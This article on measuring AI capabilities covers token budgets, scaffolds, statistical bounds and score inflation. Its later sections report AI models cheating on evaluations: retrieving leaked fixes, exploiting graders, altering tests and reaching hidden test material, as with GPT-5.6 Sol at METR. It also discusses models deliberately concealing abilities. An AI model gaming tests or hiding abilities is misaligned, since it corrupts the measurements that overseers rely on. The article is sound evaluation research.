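A fixed token budget affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any model needed for each with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take people longer also needed more tokens. A budget that is ample for a ten-minute task may therefore run out midway through a ten-hour one, and the model is then scored as failing even if it was on course to finish. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million would have reported that every model failed.

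The rate at which the need for tokens grows with task length is less certain. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. It also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that means tokens grow as human time raised to this power, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which isn't enough to get from thousands to millions. The rough figures fit better if the exponent expresses human time in terms of tokens. The number of tokens needed would then grow faster than task length, so a fixed budget would penalise longer tasks more heavily.

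AISI also estimated how the token budget changes a model's time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks. An 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the best current models, increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the horizon about seven times as long, from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

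Larger token budgets also make progress appear faster. For models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times, based on AISI's chart, of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

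A tight token budget lowers newer models' scores more because they can do more of the long tasks. A limit of 10 million tokens makes no difference to an old model that would fail a 20-hour task with any number of tokens, but it stops a new model that could finish the task with 30 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the increase than older ones.

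McFadyen and colleagues investigated the causes of this difference. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded at it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on all but HealthBench they succeeded more consistently on those tasks. On four of the six, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could do, so a tight budget limited them less. Overall, newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. There was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks.

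On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens still cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total becomes expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. The gain from each doubling may also shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports results for four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The solutions kept improving over the whole range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in budget brought a smaller improvement than the last.

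### Scaffolds, interfaces, hosts and hardware

Evaluators with the same token budget can still get different scores. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 coding problems, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, presumably in percentage points. But *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tests whether agents call the right tools, compared six models in three software frameworks and found that no model's score varied by more than 2 to 3 points. The framework may matter less when a test mainly involves choosing tools than when it requires long programming work.

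The programming interface through which an evaluator's software sends requests to a model can matter as much as the scaffold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. On tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluation software supports.

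Companies that host models can also cause problems. When Epoch AI tested open models through several hosts, one host did not properly receive the setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three. Other hosts had output limits below the 32,000 or more tokens that the larger gpt-oss model needs for GPQA-Diamond. Hosts also ran GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Independent evaluators are therefore most exposed to such faults just after a release, when they most want to publish a score.

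An evaluator that chooses a weak scaffold or a small budget still correctly measures what the model does under those conditions. A fault, such as a host cutting answers short, makes the measurement wrong even for those conditions. Both problems can lower the score. The evaluator can fix a fault by repairing the connection and repeating the run with the same set-up, but it has to change the set-up to reduce an elicitation shortfall. Some faults can also raise a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties, and leaving out 23 problems raises the score if the model would have failed most of them.

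Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how one setting can involve both a fault and a choice. Agents on Terminal-Bench work inside containers, which are isolated environments whose memory and processing power can be limited. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource configurations. The strictest shut down any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, and the most generous had no limit.

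Under the strictest resource limit, 5.8 percent of runs failed because of the infrastructure. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1 percent, but the score did not rise by more than chance could explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that are impossible with less memory. In one task, for example, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution.

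The score rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly repaired a fault. Above that, it was part of the elicitation, because it let the model solve tasks in ways it otherwise couldn't. The effect varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

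### When more effort does not help

More effort can also leave a score unchanged or lower it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different reasoning settings while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

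Much of this may be chance, since Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. Across four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning makes a model less able to do a given task, but better evidence that one run at the highest setting can miss things the model can do.

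Individual runs suggest how extra effort might do harm. One Terminal-Bench task asks the model to remove sensitive information from a software project. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

Models also sometimes abandoned good answers. McFadyen and colleagues rescored their runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer instead of the best one. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved on to a worse one. The paper also cites earlier work by Gema and colleagues in which longer reasoning reduced performance.

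Elsewhere, extra effort made no measurable difference. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Terra used 12 percent more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers agents that try to improve another model by training it further. About 14 million extra tokens improved the trained model's result on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by one problem, which was within the range of chance. The extra tokens did bring clear gains on easier tests. The agents tended to keep refining their initial strategy, so more tokens didn't help when the task needed a different one.

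The kind of effort can matter more than the amount. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80 percent when it wrote several independent solutions and the best one counted, and 58 percent when it revised its work after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78 percent with independent solutions and 93 percent with revision. The sample is very small, but an evaluator that compared the two methods only at 1,000 tokens would have chosen the one that did worse at 5,000.

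Newer models also sometimes do worse than older ones. AISI found this on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21 percent of the levels in its first trial, compared with 25 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, while using over 60 percent more tokens. *AutoLab* (2026) reports a similar decline for Qwen 3.6 Plus, although new models from three other developers improved on their predecessors. Each paper used the same scaffold for the old and new versions, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the new versions were worse at the tasks or the scaffold suited them less well.

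To avoid paying for high effort on every task, Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This solved at least as many tasks as the highest setting alone for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it requires a way to check whether an answer is right.

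## Why a low score and a high score are different evidence

An evaluator that puts more effort into elicitation often gets a higher score from the same model. That alone doesn't make the higher score the better one. When the aim is to find out the most a model can do, the case for preferring the higher score rests on three premises:

1. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task.
2. A failure does not show that the model is unable to do it, because another permitted method might have worked.
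3. An evaluator can inspect a success, but no finite search can show that every method fails.

If all three hold, the highest of several valid scores is the closest to the model's capability. Each is roughly true but needs qualifying.

### What a success shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model which completes a task has conclusively shown the capability, so test results are lower bounds on what a model can do. Some philosophers would object that a success can be a fluke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. *Does success entail ability?* concludes that success does not strictly entail ability, although closely related principles hold. It considers it plausible that past success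 entails past ability, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether the model could do the task again.

Another view in the encyclopedia, from the philosopher Romy Jaster, is that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. An evaluator can estimate such a proportion by repeating the test. If a model succeeds in all ten independent runs with the same set-up, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 74 percent. If it fails all ten, the rate is at most 26 percent with the same confidence. One success in a single run rules out only rates below 5 percent at that confidence level.

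With a fixed set-up, successes and failures are equally informative. But if capability means the highest success rate that any permitted method achieves, one method with a high success rate is enough to show high capability, while a low rate from one method is little evidence about the others.

Lucky guesses raise scores more on some tests than on others. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing, so that score is no evidence of knowledge. If the evaluator counts a question only when the model answers it correctly four times, a model that guesses independently each time gets credit for about 1 question in 256. A model that always repeats its first guess would still get credit for about a quarter of the questions.

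Success on a test task may also reveal little about the broader ability the evaluator cares about. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses only Yuan dynasty vases, a good result is relevant only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar limit. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. The lower bound therefore applies to the tasks in the test, and extending it to other tasks requires further argument.

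### What a failure leaves open

A good golfer who misses an easy putt is still able to make such putts. Someone may also fail because they lack the equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet or ball. The player keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve then and there. A model that could solve a programming task with a command line, but is tested without one, is in much the same position.

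Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which the first result was far too low. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write beyond the memory reserved for it. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent in one attempt and 100 percent when given several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that lacks part of a skill might pick it up from information in the prompt, so even failing every component of a dangerous task does not show that the model is safe.

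A failure is still evidence, however, and its weight depends on how well the evaluator elicits. Suppose that an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do a task, and that a model without the ability would appear to succeed 1 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities that the model has the ability:

| Chance that the test brings out the ability, if the model has it | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
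|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |

A success is strong evidence of ability whether the evaluator elicits well or badly. A failure is strong evidence of inability if the evaluator elicits well, but hardly changes the initial estimate if it elicits badly. This asymmetry depends on false successes being rare. If models without the ability appeared to succeed as often as badly elicited models with it, say 20 percent of the time, a success under bad elicitation would not be evidence of ability.

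Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. In the table's terms, an evaluator doesn't know which row applies to it. That is a good reason to distrust a low score from an evaluator of unknown skill. It is a weaker reason when independent evidence shows how often the evaluator's methods bring out abilities that a model has, because such evidence can make an upper bound probable without proving it.

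Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse. To judge whether people could use a model to cause harm, evaluators need to find only the abilities that an attacker could elicit. They could do this in principle if they elicit better than any attacker, for instance because they can fine-tune the model or have a version without safety training. They lose this advantage if attackers obtain the weights, and they may be unable to match a state with large resources. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this standard. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

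### Why a finite search rarely proves inability

When a model succeeds, another person can usually check the result by running the program it wrote, verifying its proof or confirming that it copied a hidden string from the target system. Proving that a model lacks a capability, however, requires ruling out every permitted method. This is possible if the definition of the capability permits only, say, three scaffolds with fixed prompts and budgets, since an evaluator can run all three many times. But if the definition permits any prompt in ordinary language, the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

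Even on a single prompt, repeated failure doesn't show that a model can't succeed. By a standard rule of thumb used in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the true success rate after K failures and no successes could still be as high as about 3/K at 95 percent confidence. For 128 failures, this is about 2.3 percent. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success.

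The problem is harder when the evaluator has to search among prompts. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible prompts, or about 1.1 trillion, and the model succeeds only on a block of 1,000. If nothing indicates where the block is, an evaluator that tries a million prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it. If it misses, it gets the same results as it would from a model that always fails.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. An evaluator that can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot reliably distinguish a circuit that never fails from one that fails on a small hidden block of inputs, even if it chooses each input based on earlier results. The theorem concerns hidden failures, but its proof depends only on how many inputs remain untested, so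 the same reasoning applies to hidden successes.

Real prompts are more predictable than this, because similar prompts often give similar results and evaluators have some idea of which ones help. This kind of structure can make a finite test conclusive, as Wu and colleagues show with parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random tests fail to tell them apart is about one in a million. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, including language models, but they have not proved it.

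An evaluator can estimate a model's average performance on a fixed distribution of tasks by testing it on a random sample of them, regardless of how the model works internally. About 400 tasks are enough to get within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The evaluator can therefore show that a model scores below 50 percent with a particular set-up, but it can't extend this result to set-ups it hasn't tried, because the ones it has tried are not a random sample of all permitted set-ups.

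*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives similar limits for situations that rarely come up in testing. If a situation occurs once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 random tests have a 37 percent chance of missing it. According to the paper, evaluators can overcome these limits by examining the model's internal workings. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a model that deliberately conceals an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

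### When the highest score is the most accurate

An equation for the errors in a score shows how far these arguments support the highest one:

x = C − u + b + e

Here x is the reported score, C is the capability, defined as a maximum, and u is the elicitation shortfall. Inflation, b, is the amount that problems such as leaked answers or faulty grading add to the score. Neither u nor b is ever negative. The letter e stood for an elicitation set-up earlier, but here it stands for chance error, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

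If b and e are both zero, x equals C − u. Every score is then at or below the capability, and the highest score is the closest to it. That score may still be far too low if every attempt at elicitation was poor.

With inflation and chance error, the highest score can be above C. Take two scores, with x₁ higher than x₂. The higher one is closer to C exactly when C lies above the midpoint between them:

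C > (x₁ + x₂) / 2

Substituting the equation for each score turns this into:

u₁ + u₂ > b₁ + b₂ + e₁ + e₂

The higher score is therefore more accurate if the two shortfalls add up to more than the inflation and chance errors combined. In the earlier example, five evaluators reported 41, 44, 46, 47 and 68 percent. The score of 68 percent is the most accurate of the five if the capability is above 57.5 percent, the midpoint between the two highest scores. The same five scores could have come about in several ways:

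| Capability (%) | Evaluator that reported 68 | Other four evaluators | Error of highest score (68) | Error of median (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Shortfall of 2 | Shortfalls of 23 to 29 | −2 | −24 |
| 60 | Shortfall of 4, inflation of 12 | Shortfalls of 13 to 19 | +8 | −14 |
| 46 | Inflation of 22 | Chance errors of −5 to +1 | +22 | 0 |

If the capability is 60 percent, the highest score, 68 percent, is still the most accurate even though it includes 12 points of inflation. But it is no longer a lower bound, because the model can't do 68 percent of the tasks. So it isn't always safe to treat the most accurate score in a set as proven.

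How much closer the highest score is to C than the others depends on how much the shortfalls vary. If all five evaluators use the same default settings and fall 20 points short, their scores differ only by chance. The highest is probably the closest to C, but only by a few points, and it is still nearly 20 points too low. The highest score is much more accurate than the others when one evaluator elicits much better than the rest and both inflation and chance error are small. If all the evaluators have the same very small shortfall, only inflation and chance separate their scores, and the highest is likely to be among the least accurate. The top score is also more likely to be due to luck when there are more evaluators.

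Effort can increase inflation while reducing the shortfall. Suppose a grading program wrongly accepts 1 percent of incorrect answers, independently each time, and one accepted answer is enough to pass a task. A model that can't do the task then has a 1 percent chance of passing with one attempt and a 63 percent chance with 100. The evaluator that tried hardest may therefore have both the smallest shortfall and the most inflation, so its successes need more checking than those of an evaluator that ran each task once.

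### What the z-score assumes

If the organiser of an AI test knew C and used it as the assigned value, an evaluator's z-score would be as follows, with σₚ again the standard deviation set for the test:

z = (b − u + e) / σₚ

The usual limits of −2 and 2 are appropriate only if results scatter evenly around the true value. AI scores do this only if u and b are absent or cancel out on average. An individual evaluator can also pass because its errors happen to cancel. If faulty elicitation lowers its score by 10 points and faulty grading raises it by 10, its z-score will be near zero.

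When the assigned value is the participants' average, it contains their average shortfall ū and their average inflation b̄. Leaving aside chance error in the average, the formula becomes:

z = [(ū − u) + (b − b̄) + e] / σₚ

Any shortfall that all participants share doesn't show up in their z-scores, and an evaluator whose result isn't inflated gets a positive z-score if it elicits better than average. Much the same happens with the median when most participants have similar shortfalls.

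### One-sided errors in physical measurement

Some physical measurements also depend on effort. Spirometry, a lung test, measures how much air a patient can blow out after a full breath. A patient who does not fill their lungs or stops blowing too early gets a low reading, although their lungs are no smaller. The technician therefore demonstrates the procedure and coaches the patient loudly throughout each blow.

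The technician records the largest reading only after checks on the machine and on each blow. Someone tests the machine each day with a 3-litre syringe, because a calibration error could affect readings in either direction. The technician rejects blows for faults such as a leak at the mouthpiece or, when measuring the volume exhaled in the first second, a cough during that second. A hesitant start is also a fault, because it usually makes the first-second reading too high. The technician aims for at least three acceptable blows. For patients over six, the two largest readings should agree to within 0.15 litres. If they don't, the patient tries again, usually up to a total of eight blows for an adult. The report then gives the largest acceptable value for each measurement, even if the values come from different blows.

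This order of work, checking for inflation and then taking the maximum, suits AI evaluation too. Spirometry also restricts the permitted methods. Some patients expel more air if they ease off after about four seconds, but the result no longer measures a fully forced breath. In spirometry, agreement between repeats is the best sign that a patient made a full effort, because half-hearted efforts tend to vary from one blow to the next. Agreement is less reassuring in AI evaluation, because an evaluator that runs the same weak scaffold ten times may get ten similar scores that are all far below what the model can do.

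Chemical extraction can also produce results that are too low. To measure a metal in soil, a chemist may first dissolve it out with acid, and any metal that stays in the soil isn't measured. The chemist can check the extraction by adding a known amount of the metal and seeing how much comes out, but if the added metal dissolves more easily than the natural metal, the extraction will look more complete than it was. Even so, a chemist would not automatically prefer the highest result, because contamination can raise a reading.

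Experiments in particle physics often report limits instead of values, and two limits can differ without conflicting. Some theories predict that protons occasionally decay into a positron and a neutral pion. In *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 in a Large Water Cherenkov Detector*, Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues looked for such decays in 1996 and 1997 data from Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water deep underground in Japan. They found none and concluded, with 90 percent confidence, that the proton's lifetime for this decay is more than 1.6 × 10³³ years. Two earlier experiments had set weaker limits of 2.6 × 10³² and 5.5 × 10³² years. A lifetime of 10³⁵ years would satisfy all three, so Shiozawa and colleagues presented theirs as the most stringent limit, not a correction of the others. With data up to 2018, *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) raised the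 limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

A simplified calculation shows where the 1.6 × 10³³ comes from. The search covered the equivalent of 25,500 tonnes of water for one year, which contains about 8.5 × 10³³ protons. In simulations, the detector and analysis recognised 44 percent of decays, so the search effectively observed about 3.7 × 10³³ protons. If the average number of detectable decays were above 2.3, the chance of seeing none would be less than 10 percent. Dividing 3.7 × 10³³ by 2.3 gives the limit.

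More observation raised the lower limit on the lifetime, much as better elicitation raises the lower bound on a capability. But the physicists could derive their limit from a failure to find any decays because they had a good estimate of their chance of detecting one if it occurred. AI evaluators can rarely derive a limit from a failure to find an ability, because they seldom have a good estimate of their chance of eliciting it if the model has it.

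## Ways a capability score can be too high

The case for trusting the highest score depends on how much of it is inflation, which can come from leaked answers, cheating, faulty grading or selective reporting. Crediting a model with tasks that it can't do by any permitted method pushes the score above its capability. If the model copies the answer to a task that it could have solved unaided, the success is invalid because it isn't evidence of ability, but crediting it doesn't inflate the score.

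A model's score can be well above its ability to work out the answers, as results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest. Programmers have already made the changes that the benchmark's tasks require, so the answer is often in a project's history or on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool and its own coding model. In 63 percent of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed off the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026).

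If 63 percent of the successes were invalid, the invalid ones made up about 55 points of the original score. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks once it could no longer look up the solutions. So 14 points is a better estimate of the inflation, though it may still be too high if the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell by a similar amount.

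*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro by three research institutions in Shanghai, closes four kinds of loophole in the original. Closing them lowered the score of one of the highest-ranked models by 21.48 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

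### Answers seen in training

Cutting off the internet doesn't help if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the full solution and had 15 turns to try to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix from the task's ID alone.

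Information that a model reveals under persistent questioning may have no effect on an ordinary run. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks, 6.2 percent of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. Some of the successes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks, so 6.2 percent is only a rough estimate of how much memory inflated the score.

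The tasks were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems (about 82), most of which caused the tests to reject correct work.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1 percent. The table converts the main findings of both audits into shares of the whole benchmark.

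| Benchmark | Finding | Share of tasks (%) | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests insist on details the task leaves open | 9.8 | lowers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests check functions the task does not mention | 5.2 | lowers |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.2 solved tasks considered almost impossible | 6.2 | probably raises |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading instructions | about 23 to 25 | lowers |
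| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass | 4.1 to 9.4 | raises |

In the first audit, OpenAI examined only SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that lower scores. If a test accepts bad solutions, models pass it easily and the task is never reviewed. The lack of lenient tests among the findings is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark has few of them.

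Memorization and faulty tests can also offset each other. When a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the name gets credit, while a better programming model that hasn't memorized it fails. The first model's total score may be close to its real ability by accident.

Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro limit how high a score can be, which provides a rough check on the highest scores. If no model could solve those tasks without leaked information, a score achieved without leaks could not exceed about 77 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classifies 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable, which would put the limit between 76 and 85 percent. Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1 percent when it could access the answers, which is above all of these limits, and 73.0 percent when it could not, which is below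 them. This is consistent with leaks having inflated the higher score, although a model can sometimes solve a faulty task without a leak by guessing an unstated requirement.

### Cheating during the test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its past test records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish between finding a solution the model shouldn't have access to and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

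Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. Models found solutions online in 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the software in 0.1 percent of runs and passed the tests without a real fix in 0.2 percent. The highest rate was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a particular software flaw. Several models produced the required effect on the target without using the flaw, and the grader checked only for the effect. These figures are lower bounds because CAISI may have missed some cases.

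An average over several models can hide a larger effect on one of them. According to CAISI, only one of five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, exploited the grader on SWE-bench Verified. It passed 5 of 498 tasks that way, which raised its score by about one percentage point.

Models attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed. In CAISI's records, they often guessed unsuccessfully at the hidden strings in Cybench, and some altered the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which the scoring system restores before grading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat on its cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try more often, and as far as it knows, its published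 results include no successful cheating. But more capable models may succeed more often when they try. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, among the newest models CAISI tested, solved tasks with answers they had found online.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A few successful exploits change a benchmark average only slightly. When cheating is common on the hardest tasks, the result can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator counts it. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result that METR (2026) published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came in three versions:

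| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In some runs, the model exploited the test environment to learn about hidden tests. In another task, it obtained hidden material that revealed the expected answer.

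The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator discards those runs and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is then shorter than a day, equal to a day or longer than a day, respectively. In the last case, the horizon is longer than any of the evaluator's tasks, so estimating it requires extending a curve past the data.

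Each way of counting rests on a doubtful assumption. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. That is probably wrong for some tasks, which makes 11.3 hours too low, although any cheating that METR missed would make it too high. If the evaluator discards the runs instead, it assumes that the remaining ones are representative. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the estimate will be too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. As a result, the confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

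The highest figure is the least defensible measure of skill at software tasks. It exceeds the standard estimate only because it counts runs that broke the rules as successes, and it is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. It also doesn't measure how easily the model gets around restrictions, because it is a time horizon in hours of software work.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. However, that figure has a wide interval and depends on METR having detected the cheating. METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also warned that the prompts in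 a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore see much less cheating from the same model on similar tasks.

### Tuning on the test and reporting the best run

The evaluator can also inflate a score without the model cheating. Epoch AI warns that an evaluator that customises its scaffold for each model may fit the scaffold to the test. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of a scaffold on the same 100 tasks and keeps the best. Some of the improvement will come from better tools or clearer instructions and will carry over to new tasks. The rest will come from luck and the peculiarities of those 100 tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold that helped Claude Opus 4.6 greatly on one game and not at all on another is an extreme case of an improvement that didn't carry over.

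Developers can make a similar selection among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between the answers of two unnamed models. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Because these were different models, the best result may partly reflect a better model. But it also benefits from chance, and readers who don't know about the other 26 can't allow for that.

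To find a model's maximum performance, an evaluator has to try many set-ups and keep the best. This inflates the score when the evaluator uses the same results both to choose the set-up and to report its score. Testing the chosen set-up on separate tasks keeps the real improvement and removes the part that came from luck or from fitting the first set of tasks.

### Telling the model whether it was right

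Evaluators disagree about tests in which a model learns whether its answer was correct and may try again. In AISI's experiment with large token budgets, this feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting answers gained 12.7 points without the feedback and 16.0 points with it.

One argument for allowing feedback in a test is that many users get it anyway. A programmer can run the code, a mathematician can have a program check a formal proof, and an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. A test without feedback would understate what these people can get from the model. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where this kind of external check exists, and less so for open-ended questions that need expert reasoning. Someone who needs to ask a difficult medical question usually can't tell which of five answers is right.

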